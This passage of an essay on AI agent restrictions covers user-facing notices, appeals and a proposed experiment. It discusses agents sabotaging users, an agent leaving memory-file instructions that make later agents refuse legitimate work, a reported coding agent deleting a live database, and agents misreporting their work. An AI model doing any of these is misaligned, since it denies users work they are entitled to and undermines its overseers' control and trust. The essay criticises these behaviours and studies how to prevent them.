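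The post also predicts, more speculatively, that a model trained to sabotage users in some cases will learn to do so in others, and that customers will abandon careful companies for careless ones. Both predictions are plausible, but the post offers no evidence for either. A critic could also say that a good employee who discovered a theft in progress would cut off the thief's access. hadad partly concedes this by allowing for "certain very extreme cases". Still, an agent in that position could usually alert someone who has the authority to cut off access and who can find out whether the thief is really the auditor.

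The post's memory file example should distinguish between a note explaining why an agent stopped and an instruction telling later agents to refuse. Agents should leave explanations where users can read them, such as "Stopped at section 4 because company settings exclude staff records", which helps the next agent and the worker. They should never instruct every later agent to refuse the report, because that would turn one possibly mistaken judgment into a lasting restriction that the worker may never find.

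Limiting an agent's permissions protects users better than relying on its good intentions. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* reports that Jer Crane, founder of the software company PocketOS, wrote that a coding agent had deleted the company's live database, after which a cloud provider allegedly deleted the backups. This was a failure rather than a refusal, but the loss would have been the same either way. An agent without permission to delete a database or change anyone's access can't do so by mistake, in protest, or because an attacker has fooled it.

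### After the limit

A user who thinks a limit is wrong needs a way to appeal and get a decision about her own case, as well as a feedback button. On its help page, Anthropic invites people to report blocks that seem mistaken and says the reports help it narrow its filters. This feedback improves the filters for future users without settling the case of the person who sent it.

An appeal needs a deadline, an answer and a reviewer who can change the outcome. The form should attach the blocked request automatically, so the user doesn't have to describe it from memory. A person should handle appeals that concern an account, someone's livelihood or an urgent need. For one blocked message, a retry or a second automatic check may be enough. Appeals take reviewers' time, and attackers can use them to learn what gets through. The company can limit what attackers learn by reporting the outcome without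 saying what triggered the block.

Some users need a person to contact more than they need the restriction lifted, particularly after a distressing conversation that the assistant can't repair as a therapist might. Such a contact is easier to arrange in an office, where the notice can name the colleague who handles the matter.

When a restriction ends, the user should be able to see that it has ended and which parts of her work it affected. If the question about leaking solvent moved her report to a weaker model, the agent could later list the sections that model drafted and offer to redo them. If the restriction was a mistake, the company should tell her so and remove any mark it left on her account. The research on pilots who lost track of their autopilot's mode gives some reason to announce the end of a restriction as clearly as its start. The other suggestions in this paragraph, like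 most of the advice on appeals, are based on reasoning rather than research.

### A notice for the office worker

The office worker has asked her agent for a quarterly report. It has finished the sections on revenue and costs, and her company's settings don't let it use staff records. A poor notice might read:

> I'm sorry, but I'm not comfortable continuing with this. Respecting your colleagues' privacy is important. Some features may be limited. You can try again later.

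A better one would come from the system:

> **The agent did not write section 4, Staff departures.** Human Resources has set this agent not to use staff records. The setting applies to everyone in Finance and does not mean you did anything wrong. Sections 1 to 3 are complete and saved, and the agent can still edit them and write section 5. The setting stays in place until Human Resources changes it. You can contact Dana Ortiz in Human Resources for the figures or to ask for a review. She replies within two working days.

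The better notice is more than twice as long, so the bold first sentence has to be enough for people who read nothing else. The table explains the changes.

| Change | Reason | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Names the missing section, instead of "this" and "some features" | She knows what the report lacks and won't send it off as complete | Reasoning |
| Names Human Resources, instead of "I'm not comfortable" | She can see that rewording the request won't help | Interviews, for separating the system from the assistant |
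| Drops the remark about respecting colleagues | The remark accuses her of prying | Interviews, in which users felt shamed by such wording |
| States that the setting applies to everyone | She needn't wonder whether somebody is watching her | Interviews |
| Lists what is finished and what still works | She can carry on with the rest | Reasoning, and the cases of agents that misreported their work |
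| Replaces "try again later" with what would end the limit | Trying again later would waste her time | A case: companion users who kept trying to fix an unclear change |
| Gives a name and a deadline | She can get the figures or challenge the decision | Reasoning |

The notice also no longer apologizes, because the agent was right to leave the section out and an apology would not get the user the figures. A company that finds this too cold could add "We know this may hold up your report" without making the notice less accurate.

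### Testing the notice

A company could test whether the better notice works by having office workers finish a quarterly report with an agent that stops at one section. It would randomly assign each person one of the two notices, supply a staff directory and someone to play Human Resources, and pay a bonus for a complete report. Half the people in each group should meet a justified limit, such as one on the reasons for departures, and the other half a mistaken one, in which the agent withholds a total that the company's rules allow it to give. A good notice would lead more people to ask for a review of the mistaken limit, without leading everyone to contest the justified one.

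| Measure | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Understanding | Three questions with right answers: what the agent left out, what it can still do, and what would end the limit |
| Attribution | The person picks who set the limit, and says whether she thinks anyone suspects her |
| Task completion | The report contains everything the rules allow, and she got it by a permitted route |
| Abandonment | She quits, or stops using the agent for sections it could still write |
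| Satisfaction | A rating from 1 to 7 |

The transparency ratings in *Let Them Down Easy!* suggest that people are poor judges of how much a reply has told them, so testing whether they understood the notice requires questions with right answers. These questions should come at the end, since asking them earlier would send people back to reread the notice. Anyone who quits should also get the questions before leaving, because the analysis would otherwise leave out the people the notice served worst.

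The company should choose one main measure in advance, and understanding is the natural choice. Suppose half the people understand the poor notice correctly, and the company wants to detect a rise to 65 percent. With an 80 percent chance of detecting it and a two-sided 5 percent risk of a false alarm, the approximate number of people per group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

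Here p₁ is 0.50 and p₂ is 0.65. The result is 7.84 × 0.4775 / 0.0225, or about 166 people per group, and a slightly more exact formula gives 170. Kocielnik and colleagues excluded 19 percent of the participants in their larger experiment for failing attention checks. If the company lost the same share, it would need to recruit about 210 people per group.

A third group could see the better notice rewritten with "I", to test whether the voice matters. That effect is probably smaller, so it would take more people to detect. Telling 65 percent from 70 percent would take almost 1,400 people per group. A company with many users could run that comparison in its product and also check whether people still use the agent a month later.

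Before seeing the results, the company should decide what it will do if the measures conflict. If people understand the better notice and finish more reports but like it less, the company should keep it and work on the tone. If they like it more but understand it no better, the company should not count it as a success, because it still leaves them confused.
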